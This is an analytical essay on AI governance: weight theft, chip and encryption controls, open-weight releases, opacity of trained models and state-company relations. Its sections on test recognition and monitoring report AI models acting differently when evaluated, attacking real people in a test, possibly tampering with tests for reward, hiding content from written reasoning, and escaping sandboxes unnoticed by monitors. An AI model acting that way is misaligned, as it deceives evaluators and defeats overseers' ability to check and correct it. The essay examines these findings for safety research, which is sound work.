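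The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a person with the weights has everything needed to do harm, but they still need chips. Even compressed, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a home computer. A server with eight of the latest Nvidia chips can hold it, and at $4 per chip per hour the server would cost $32 an hour to rent, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Serving a million people at once would take thousands of servers, which are much harder to hide.

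The need for chips therefore still limits how widely someone can use a leaked model, but it barely limits access to the model. The limit on use helps prevent harms that need scale, such as those from running a million agents at once. It does little to prevent a single break-in, since GPT-6.2 Astra's typical break-in in AISI's tests cost only $168.

### Chips and uranium

Because chips are scarce, some researchers want governments to control them as they do uranium. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare training a model with enriching uranium. Both are long, difficult and expensive, and both depend on an input that governments could track. They find the comparison encouraging, since there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years, but they also list several ways it fails.

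| | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the export-control list | Only one company at some steps |
| Detection | Radiation gives it away at borders | No radiation |
| Range of uses | Fairly narrow | Very wide |
| Making a second weapon or model | Takes as much material again | Takes a copy of the file |
| Amount needed over time | Set largely by physics | Falls as algorithms improve |

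In the manufacturers' row, chips are easier to control than uranium, because a government can control a trade more easily if the whole industry depends on one firm. In most of the other rows, uranium is easier to control. For example, inspectors can match radiation to the precise chemistry of uranium, but customs officers have no comparable way to tell whether a crate holds AI chips or ordinary electronics.

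The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on copying. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and a second takes about as much again, so every weapon in an arsenal needs its own supply of scarce material. Producing the first copy of an AI model takes scarce chips, but the file can then be duplicated at will and the chips reused. Sastry and colleagues say that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights, which would let someone with moderate expertise skip the training.

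Chip controls also weaken with time. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues roughly estimated, a model as capable as one that needs 4,000 chips today could be trained on about 19 in three years. Even if progress were slower, chip controls would mainly delay others from obtaining a capability, and governments have to use the delay to prepare. The uranium comparison is a reasonable argument for watching who trains the largest models, but it offers little guidance on what to do after somebody publishes one.

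### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have also tried to control information itself. Until the 1970s, the government did almost all encryption work in the United States. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA) worried that foreigners would use it to hide from American spies. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to export it.

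In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypted email on a personal computer. Somebody posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had it. Customs officials opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993 and dropped it three years later without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, since the export rules exempted printed matter. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and turned them back into working software.

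The government was also losing in court over the rules. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, argued that source code was speech under the First Amendment. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, though the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export most encryption products after a single review and let people post source code online if they notified officials. Three months later another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code.

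Vermeer thinks the controls very probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the determined users the NSA feared most obtained it anyway. The controls also caused American software firms to lose sales to foreign rivals. To comply, companies shipped weak "export-grade" encryption, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to use it.

Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that relies heavily on controlling software or weights. That's persuasive for weights already on the internet, but less so for weights that a company has never released. The mathematics of public-key cryptography was in print, and a good programmer could write a version of PGP from it. A frontier model's weights come from a training run, so nobody can write them out after reading a paper. Unlike PGP, Kimi K3.1 Pro also doesn't run on just any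 personal computer. The legal lesson is uncertain too, since American courts haven't yet decided whether billions of numbers that no person wrote count as speech.

### EternalBlue

Keeping a file secret is hard, even for an intelligence agency. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote a tool, EternalBlue, that used it to take over other people's computers, but the agency lost control of the tool. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

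On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded a ransom and spread by itself to other machines. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which had been able to use an American weapon without developing its own.

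This is a better precedent than PGP for the theft of a model, because the NSA wanted to keep EternalBlue secret and had ample means to do so. It is only one case, however, and the public doesn't hear about the tools that stayed secret. A large stolen model would also need a server of its own, whereas WannaCry could run on the hospital computers it infected. On the other hand, EternalBlue used one flaw, and Microsoft's patch protected every computer that installed it, but no single patch would protect against a model that can find new flaws.

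### When every copy has the same fault

Apart from theft, low copying costs create the risk that many AI systems will fail together because they are copies of the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the systems are different and fail independently, about one hospital a year will have a failure, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 use the same model and it has a fault that affects them all, the average is still one failure a year, but it comes from a 1% chance that every hospital's system fails at once.

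To produce hybrid corn, seed companies had to stop some plants from pollinating themselves, so workers pulled off the tassels by hand. Breeders then found a hereditary trait, Texas cytoplasm, that made the plants' pollen sterile and this work unnecessary. By 1970 about 85% of American corn carried the trait, which also made corn unusually vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. That year the disease spread north from Florida and destroyed about 15% of the national crop, worth around $1 billion at the time.

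The many varieties of corn in the fields failed together because they shared one trait. AI models from different companies may also share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models often worked on ChatGPT as well. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

Repairs can be copied too, and they can spread faster in AI than in corn. Seed companies went back to ordinary corn and grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places, but they still had to wait for plants to grow. A company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every customer in an afternoon. A bad repair can spread just as fast. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. With open-weight models, users decide whether to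 install a repair, and those who prefer the faulty version can keep it.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Three companies published the weights of very large models within six weeks. Mistral released Large 4 in late October, after three weeks of extra training that raised its coding and cyber-defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon with Ergo on 1 December.

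*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding the first day a public closed model reached an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. These are minimum figures, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer gap for hacking and other cyber skills.

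The gap also depends on the test. Amazon (2026) published scores on a public coding test and on private tasks that it drew from its own business and kept out of Ergo's training.

| | Public coding test (DeepSWE) | Amazon's private coding tasks | Amazon's private very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
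| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |

The best open model beats both closed ones on the public test, but it falls well behind them on the private tasks and much further behind on very long ones. Developers may be training their models towards well-known tests, or the private tasks may be harder. Amazon also had an interest in choosing tasks that suit Ergo. Either way, open models probably lag by more than three months on long, unfamiliar work.

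Supporters of open release want people to control the AI they depend on. An organisation that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, adapt it and keep its data private, and no supplier can withdraw it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Outside researchers can also examine an open model far more closely than one they can use only through a company's website. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

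Opponents of releasing model weights point out that release is permanent and that users can remove the safeguards. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But in 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200. A refusal rate measured before release shows how the model responds to ordinary users, but very little about what a determined criminal could do with it. Mistral also spent three weeks testing the model with security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights, which was more useful because the company could still have withheld the model.

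How much harm a release adds depends on what people can do while only closed models have a given ability. Software companies can use those models to find and fix flaws before anyone can use an open model to exploit them. The patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but hundreds of thousands of computers still didn't have it. A lag of six or seven months would give defenders more time, which helps only if they install the patches. That lag would be much too short for dangers that take years to remedy, such as a new disease that needs a vaccine, so the case for withholding weights is strongest for those dangers.

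## Opacity of trained systems

Developers can read every weight in a trained model and still not know everything it will do, because they did not write the rules it follows.

A programmer can write a spam filter line by line, with rules such as moving any stranger's message about a lottery to the junk folder. Engineers who train a filter write no such rule. They choose the data (perhaps 100,000 messages that people have already sorted), the objective (as few mistakes as possible) and the structure (how many weights there are and how they connect). A computer then works out, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

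new weight = old weight − rate × slope of the error

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The computer repeats this for every weight, many thousands of times. It makes each change for the same reason, that the change should reduce the error, so the process leaves no record of what any weight is for. If most of the spam in the data arrived at night, the filter may learn to rate messages sent at night as more likely to be spam, though no engineer chose that rule. Engineers train language models with the same procedure on a far larger scale, then add rounds of training that reward preferred answers.

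Developers may therefore not know a model's mechanism, meaning how it gets from an input to an output. They may also not know how it will behave in conditions unlike its training and tests. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing can't completely remove this ignorance, partly because behaviour also depends on the software and people around the model. Developers may not know the model's aims either, meaning the results it will keep steering towards when circumstances change. If they reward an agent whenever a program it writes passes its tests, the agent might learn to aim for working programs or just for passes, and nobody could tell which until it had a chance to tamper with the tests.

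People have lived with some of this ignorance before, but seldom with all of it.

| | Mechanism | Behaviour in new conditions | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and aircraft | Well understood | Mostly predictable from theory | None |
| Early steam engines | Poorly understood | Learned from failures | None |
| Aspirin and anaesthetics | Unknown for decades, or still disputed | Learned from trials and long use | None |
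| Dogs and potatoes | Mostly unknown to breeders | Learned over generations | Dogs have some, which owners can often read |
| AI models | Partly understood | Learned from tests and use | Uncertain |

### Making things safe without understanding them

Engineers know why a wing holds up, but not exactly which gusts it will meet or which flaws its metal contains, so they add a safety margin. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service. When Boeing bent a 777's wings until they broke in a 1995 test, they failed at 1.54 times that expected load. Margins work because strength lies on a single scale, so a beam that holds ten tonnes will almost certainly hold five. Trained models are less consistent, since one that solves a hard problem can fail an easier one, and one that refuses a plain request may comply when the user rewords it as a story.

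Inspection can catch some failures that theory doesn't predict. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The fuselage split from metal fatigue after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Airlines now check for cracks on a schedule, which works because cracks usually grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. An AI model's weights don't wear out, and its first serious failure may come without smaller ones as a warning.

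Steam engines are a better precedent for building first and understanding later. Newcomen's engine was at work in 1712, while the main laws of thermodynamics date from around 1850. Boilermakers didn't need those laws to know that pressure could burst a boiler. They tested new boilers by filling them with cold water and pumping the pressure above the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without the violence of a steam explosion. From 1852, American law required a test of this kind on passenger steamboats. Boilers went on exploding for decades, since a single test could not reveal later corrosion or a careless crew, but it did let people check for a known danger under conditions where a failure did little harm. Developers try to do the same when they test an AI agent in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from everything else. This method works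 for AI if the isolation holds and the agent acts as it would outside the sandbox.

Doctors have managed with even less theory. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but only in 1971 did John Vane discover that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness. Doctors learned what these drugs do by giving them to people and comparing the results. After several disasters, governments required companies to run trials before selling new drugs.

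Knowing how aspirin works didn't make its effects fully predictable. In the early 1980s, American officials warned that children who took it for flu or chickenpox were at greater risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver. Aspirin had been on sale for eighty years by then, and doctors found the danger by continuing to monitor patients. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) finds few ways to monitor AI systems after release, because nearly all the checks happen beforehand.

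Breeding is the closest analogy to training, because breeders choose which plants or animals to breed, and biological processes produce the result. In 1967 American researchers released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps. It had a wild South American species among its ancestors and contained about 30 milligrams of natural toxins per 100 grams, above the usual safety limit of 20. Some people who ate it felt sick, and it was withdrawn from sale in 1970.

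Breeders now measure these toxins in new varieties, and they later used Lenape as a parent of popular crisp potatoes that are safe to eat. They could do this because they knew which toxins to look for and laboratories could measure them. AI developers can run similar checks for known faults, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, but they have no equivalent measurement for harmful aims.

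Dogs have aims, and breeders have changed them by selecting for guarding, herding or gentleness. People judge a dog's intentions from signs such as a growl, using what humans have learned from living with dogs for thousands of years. The easiest signs to read in an AI model are the sentences it writes, but developers train it to write sentences that people like.

### Tests that a model can recognise

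Doctors can apply a drug trial's results to later patients only if the drug acts the same way in the trial and in ordinary treatment. In a 1988 trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. Researchers give some patients dummy pills because patients can notice that they are in a trial, and hope alone may make them feel better. This method works because the aspirin can't notice that it is being tested.

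Developers who test a model before release also assume that it will behave the same way afterwards. The assumption fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does. There is plenty of evidence that models can recognise tests. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It may still have decided in some of those runs that the situation was real, so 96% isn't the share in which it recognised the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

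The effect of test awareness on behaviour is less certain. Anthropic reports that it seemed to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a figure based on tools that read the model's internal activity. The share was 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much behaviour changed, or even whether the models behaved better or worse.

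A model may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. As in Anthropic's own investigation, the model often explained away signs that its targets were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

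Tests are still worth running, because harmful behaviour in a test is a warning even when the model wrote that the people in the scenario weren't real. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than a good result in a drug trial, and it gets weaker as models become better at recognising tests.

### Monitoring during use

Besides relying on trials, anaesthetists watch a patient's breathing, blood pressure and oxygen throughout an operation and adjust the dose as they go. In American hospitals around 1950, anaesthesia caused roughly one death per 1,560 operations. Better drugs, training and monitoring have since brought the rate in rich countries to well under one in 10,000, though there is still no settled theory of how anaesthetics work.

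Developers also monitor AI agents, often by having another model read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Anaesthetists can rely on their instruments because a patient's blood oxygen does not depend on whether anyone is measuring it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

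凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

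AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The latest model AISI tested, which it calls only DERWENT, did so in 32% of its attempts.

The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so monitoring still works best when misbehaviour takes a lot of effort, but models can increasingly do things without visible effort.

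Some of the decline may be avoidable, because developers choose how to train their models, whereas hospitals can't choose a patient's physiology. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a few measures of how readable their models' reasoning is, which would give them a reason to keep it readable.

### What a model allows that a patient does not

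Researchers can copy a model, reset it to the same starting point and change one detail of its situation, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both aspirin and a placebo at the same moment. Copying also makes very large trials possible. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A drug trial of 3,000 people with no case of a given side effect can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one in 1,000. Three million runs of a model without a failure would rule out a rate above about one in a million.

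That calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test, so it can be misleading if the model recognises tests, no matter how many runs there are. But researchers can interfere with that recognition. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity linked to test awareness in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that it then misbehaved somewhat more often. The nearest medical equivalent would be making a patient forget about the trial, which doctors cannot do.

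Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has produced surprisingly encouraging results about how models work. Researchers often study neurons, units that each combine many inputs into one number. In 2023, the standard view was that many neurons respond to unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

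In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this evidence had misled the field. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimates that in one open model about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are unexplained. The figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what "one job" means. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

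Later work supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in each case. A fact is spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

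The strongest evidence comes from prediction, since a description may sound right and still be worthless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that common methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a judge model short descriptions of neurons. The judge used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that switching off the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations increased the studied model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

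That second study measured only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token (a word or part of a word). A researcher who understood each of those neurons might still be unable to predict what they will do together.

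In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still hold in unfamiliar situations, such as gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model must learn on the spot, and whether the methods work on companies' private models. Explaining behaviour on ordinary text is useful, but safety researchers worry mostly about unusual cases.

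A model's aims remain the hardest part of it to read. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap show that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into a model, though neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. This is progress towards something like the potato breeders' toxin test, but it does not yet let developers establish that a model has no harmful aim. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it is "very unlikely" to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It also lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes and that harmful tendencies confined to certain contexts may be harder to find.

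### Proofs about ordinary software

Opaque models can help make other software less opaque. Claude and other language models can write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary programs. Such a proof can establish, for example, that a program will never crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, including inputs that nobody has tried.

A much simpler program checks each step of Claude's proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude or understand how it found them. People do have to check that the proved property is the one they care about. "No memory errors" has an exact definition in terms of what a program does. The arithmetic inside Claude is just as exact, but nobody has defined "does not deceive its user" in a way that a proof checker could apply to Claude's weights. Developers can therefore demand proofs for some of the code a model writes, but they still have to judge the model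 itself by testing, monitoring and examining it.

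## Private companies and state programmes

The company that trained a frontier model usually decides who can examine it. Many people see this as a break with the past, because they believe governments built the earlier technologies that could cause mass harm and so controlled them from the start, whereas companies lead AI and governments have to catch up. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) describes part of this change, the shift of work from state-funded laboratories and firms with strong national ties to global corporations with commercial aims.

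Leading a technology can mean paying for it, employing the experts, owning the result, or deciding when to use or release it. These four roles have often belonged to different organisations.

| | Who paid | Who employed the experts | Who owned the result | Who decided on use or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | US government | Companies and universities, mostly | US government | The president |
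| Dynamite, from 1867 | Alfred Nobel and investors | Nobel's companies | Nobel's companies | Nobel's companies, later under licence |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Dye companies, then the German government | Companies and a research institute | Companies (the plants), the army (the gas) | The German army |
| Aeroplanes, 1903–14 | Inventors and investors, mostly | Inventors' own firms | Patent holders | Makers, with armies as major buyers |
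| Insulin from bacteria, 1973–82 | Public grants, then investors | Universities, then companies | Universities and companies | Companies, with a regulator's approval |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Companies and investors | Companies | Companies | Companies, mostly |

### The Manhattan Project

Even the atomic bomb began as scientific research and only later became a government project. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists published freely on it for more than a year. The American government's first grant for the research, in early 1940, was $6,000. The army took over the work in 1942, before anyone had built a working reactor.

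By the end of 1945 the US government had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, or roughly $35 billion in today's prices. About 125,000 people worked on it at its peak in mid-1944. Only about 4% of the money went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, while more than four-fifths went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium for the bomb.

Private companies ran the Manhattan Project's plants. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, and DuPont built and operated the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had called DuPont a merchant of death after the First World War, and it didn't want to profit from another weapon. The government hired much of its expertise from companies but owned the plants and everything they produced.

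The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned this wartime arrangement into a legal monopoly. A civilian commission owned all the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and information about weapons was secret by default, no matter who produced it. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964.

This monopoly was much easier to keep because no private customer wanted an atomic bomb. DuPont could not have threatened to sell plutonium to somebody else. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, so they can pay for their research without the government and lose relatively little if it stops buying.

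### Dangerous technologies from private firms

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 and sold it to mines and railway builders. When he died in 1896, he had about 90 factories in some 20 countries. Governments were by then controlling explosives mainly through licences, but they also used the police. After Nobel, who lived in Paris, sold a new military explosive to Italy, French police searched his laboratory, and he moved to Italy in 1891.

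The German chemical industry is a closer precedent for AI because it served civilians first. In 1913 the dye company BASF opened a plant that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air, mainly for fertiliser. After war broke out the next year, the British blockade cut off the Chilean nitrates that Germany needed for explosives, and the government paid BASF to help replace them. The chlorine that German troops released at Ypres in April 1915 also came from the dye industry. Officials had not planned this capacity, but they could use it within months because the war made the government the industry's most important customer.

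The US War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 to build a flying machine, which fell into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later, the Wright brothers flew one they had paid for themselves. The army bought its first aeroplane in 1909. In 1917, the government pressed manufacturers to share their patents because patent disputes were holding up aircraft production.

Biotechnology had public and private leaders at the same time. Scientists with public grants learned to splice genes in 1973, and the company Genentech used the method to make human insulin, which went on sale in 1982. The American government's 1976 safety guidelines for this research were mandatory only for laboratories with federal funding and voluntary for companies. In the same years, the Soviet government was secretly developing biological weapons on a very large scale.

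A company can even take over the work of a state. The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. From 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal, and by 1803 it had an army of about 200,000. Parliament could have revoked its privileges, but the company lent the government money and some members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament began to supervise it in 1773 and removed it from power only in 1858, after a major rebellion. Supervision was also difficult because India was months away from London by ship. Governments don't face that delay with AI companies, but they could still find them hard to supervise if they come to rely on a few companies' models for defence or tax collection.

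These cases refute the claim that governments always controlled dangerous technologies from the start. But no private firm on the list built a weapon that could destroy a city, and the state did lead the development of weapons that powerful.

### How control changes hands

Leung follows the state, firms and researchers through the life of what she calls a strategic general-purpose technology, one with great economic value and a substantial effect on national security. She divides that life into three phases and tests the pattern against American history.

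| | Emergence | Commercialisation | Consolidation and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | From 2013 | |

In a technology's early phases, the state, firms and researchers mostly help one another. The state needs the firms' products, and both pay for research. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, talent and products to foreign rivals. The encryption dispute of the 1990s fits this pattern well.

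The conclusion depends partly on the starting dates. A history of aerospace that begins in 1957, the year of the first satellite, leaves out the Wrights and half a century of private aircraft makers. All three cases are also American, so they don't show what happens where the state has more power over firms. In China, for example, companies must pass a government security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public.

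Leung's forecasts for AI are a better test, because she made them in 2019. She expected the law to constrain AI firms more, and governments to press them harder to serve national defence. Some firms would clash with the public and their own researchers, while others would sell to the state with little conflict. Researchers would lose political influence, and the state would exert more control through tools such as export controls. The forecasts about defence and export controls have held up well. The one about researchers is harder to assess, since AI company employees are still protesting and there is no agreed measure of their influence.

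### Who pays for AI

The state also funded early AI research. The Pentagon's research agency gave MIT more than $2 million in 1963 for computing research that included AI, and it supported the field for decades. Private spending now dominates. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

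| | Spending |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1945 | About $35 billion in today's prices |
| US Genesis Mission | $5 billion |
| Four companies, July to September 2026 | Over $210 billion |
| Four companies, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion |

In three months the four companies spent about six times the cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little because the wartime economy was much smaller, but the companies' spending is also larger as a share of output. The project took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, and the companies' 2026 plans equal more than 2%. However, the companies' figure covers all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and they will use much of the new equipment to serve customers rather than to train new models.

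The Genesis Mission, run by the Department of Energy, is the American government's main programme for AI in science. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Several agencies are contributing to the $5 billion programme (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). At their latest quarterly rate, the four companies spend that amount in a little over two days.

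Some politicians want a Manhattan Project for AI. The Genesis Mission involves some of the same names, with Los Alamos and its offshoot Sandia leading 13 of its projects (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*), but it is organised very differently. Of the first 278 awards, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4. The largest is $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) also says that the teams will get AI models through industry partners. Government scientists in the Genesis Mission therefore work with models that companies supply, whereas in 1944 companies worked in plants that the government owned.

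### What governments already control

Governments have some power over AI companies without owning them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 it announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, then withdrew the rule in May before companies had to comply. Officials can therefore claim authority over a privately owned model, although the 2025 rule covered only transfers abroad.

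Data centres need grid connections, building permits and often permission to burn gas. Elon Musk's company xAI had to get a permit from the county health department in Memphis for the turbines that powered its Colossus computer. Such permits can delay a data centre for months, but a county health official assesses air pollution and has no say over which AI models the computers will train.

Consumer law applies to the products themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Each subpoena is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to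 Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

The FTC applied real pressure without needing a new AI law. But its powers concern harm to consumers, so they are much better suited to misleading product claims than to dangerous models that no customer has used. Newer state and European laws deal with safety more directly.

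### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has used its power as a customer more forcefully. Anthropic let the American military use Claude, but its contract prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept such terms within three days, and it refused on the 26th. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

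Anthropic lost a $200 million contract (Open Magazine's *The Claude War*) and says the designation has cost it billions in other business. OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first action against Anthropic (Fortune's *Judge*, 2026).

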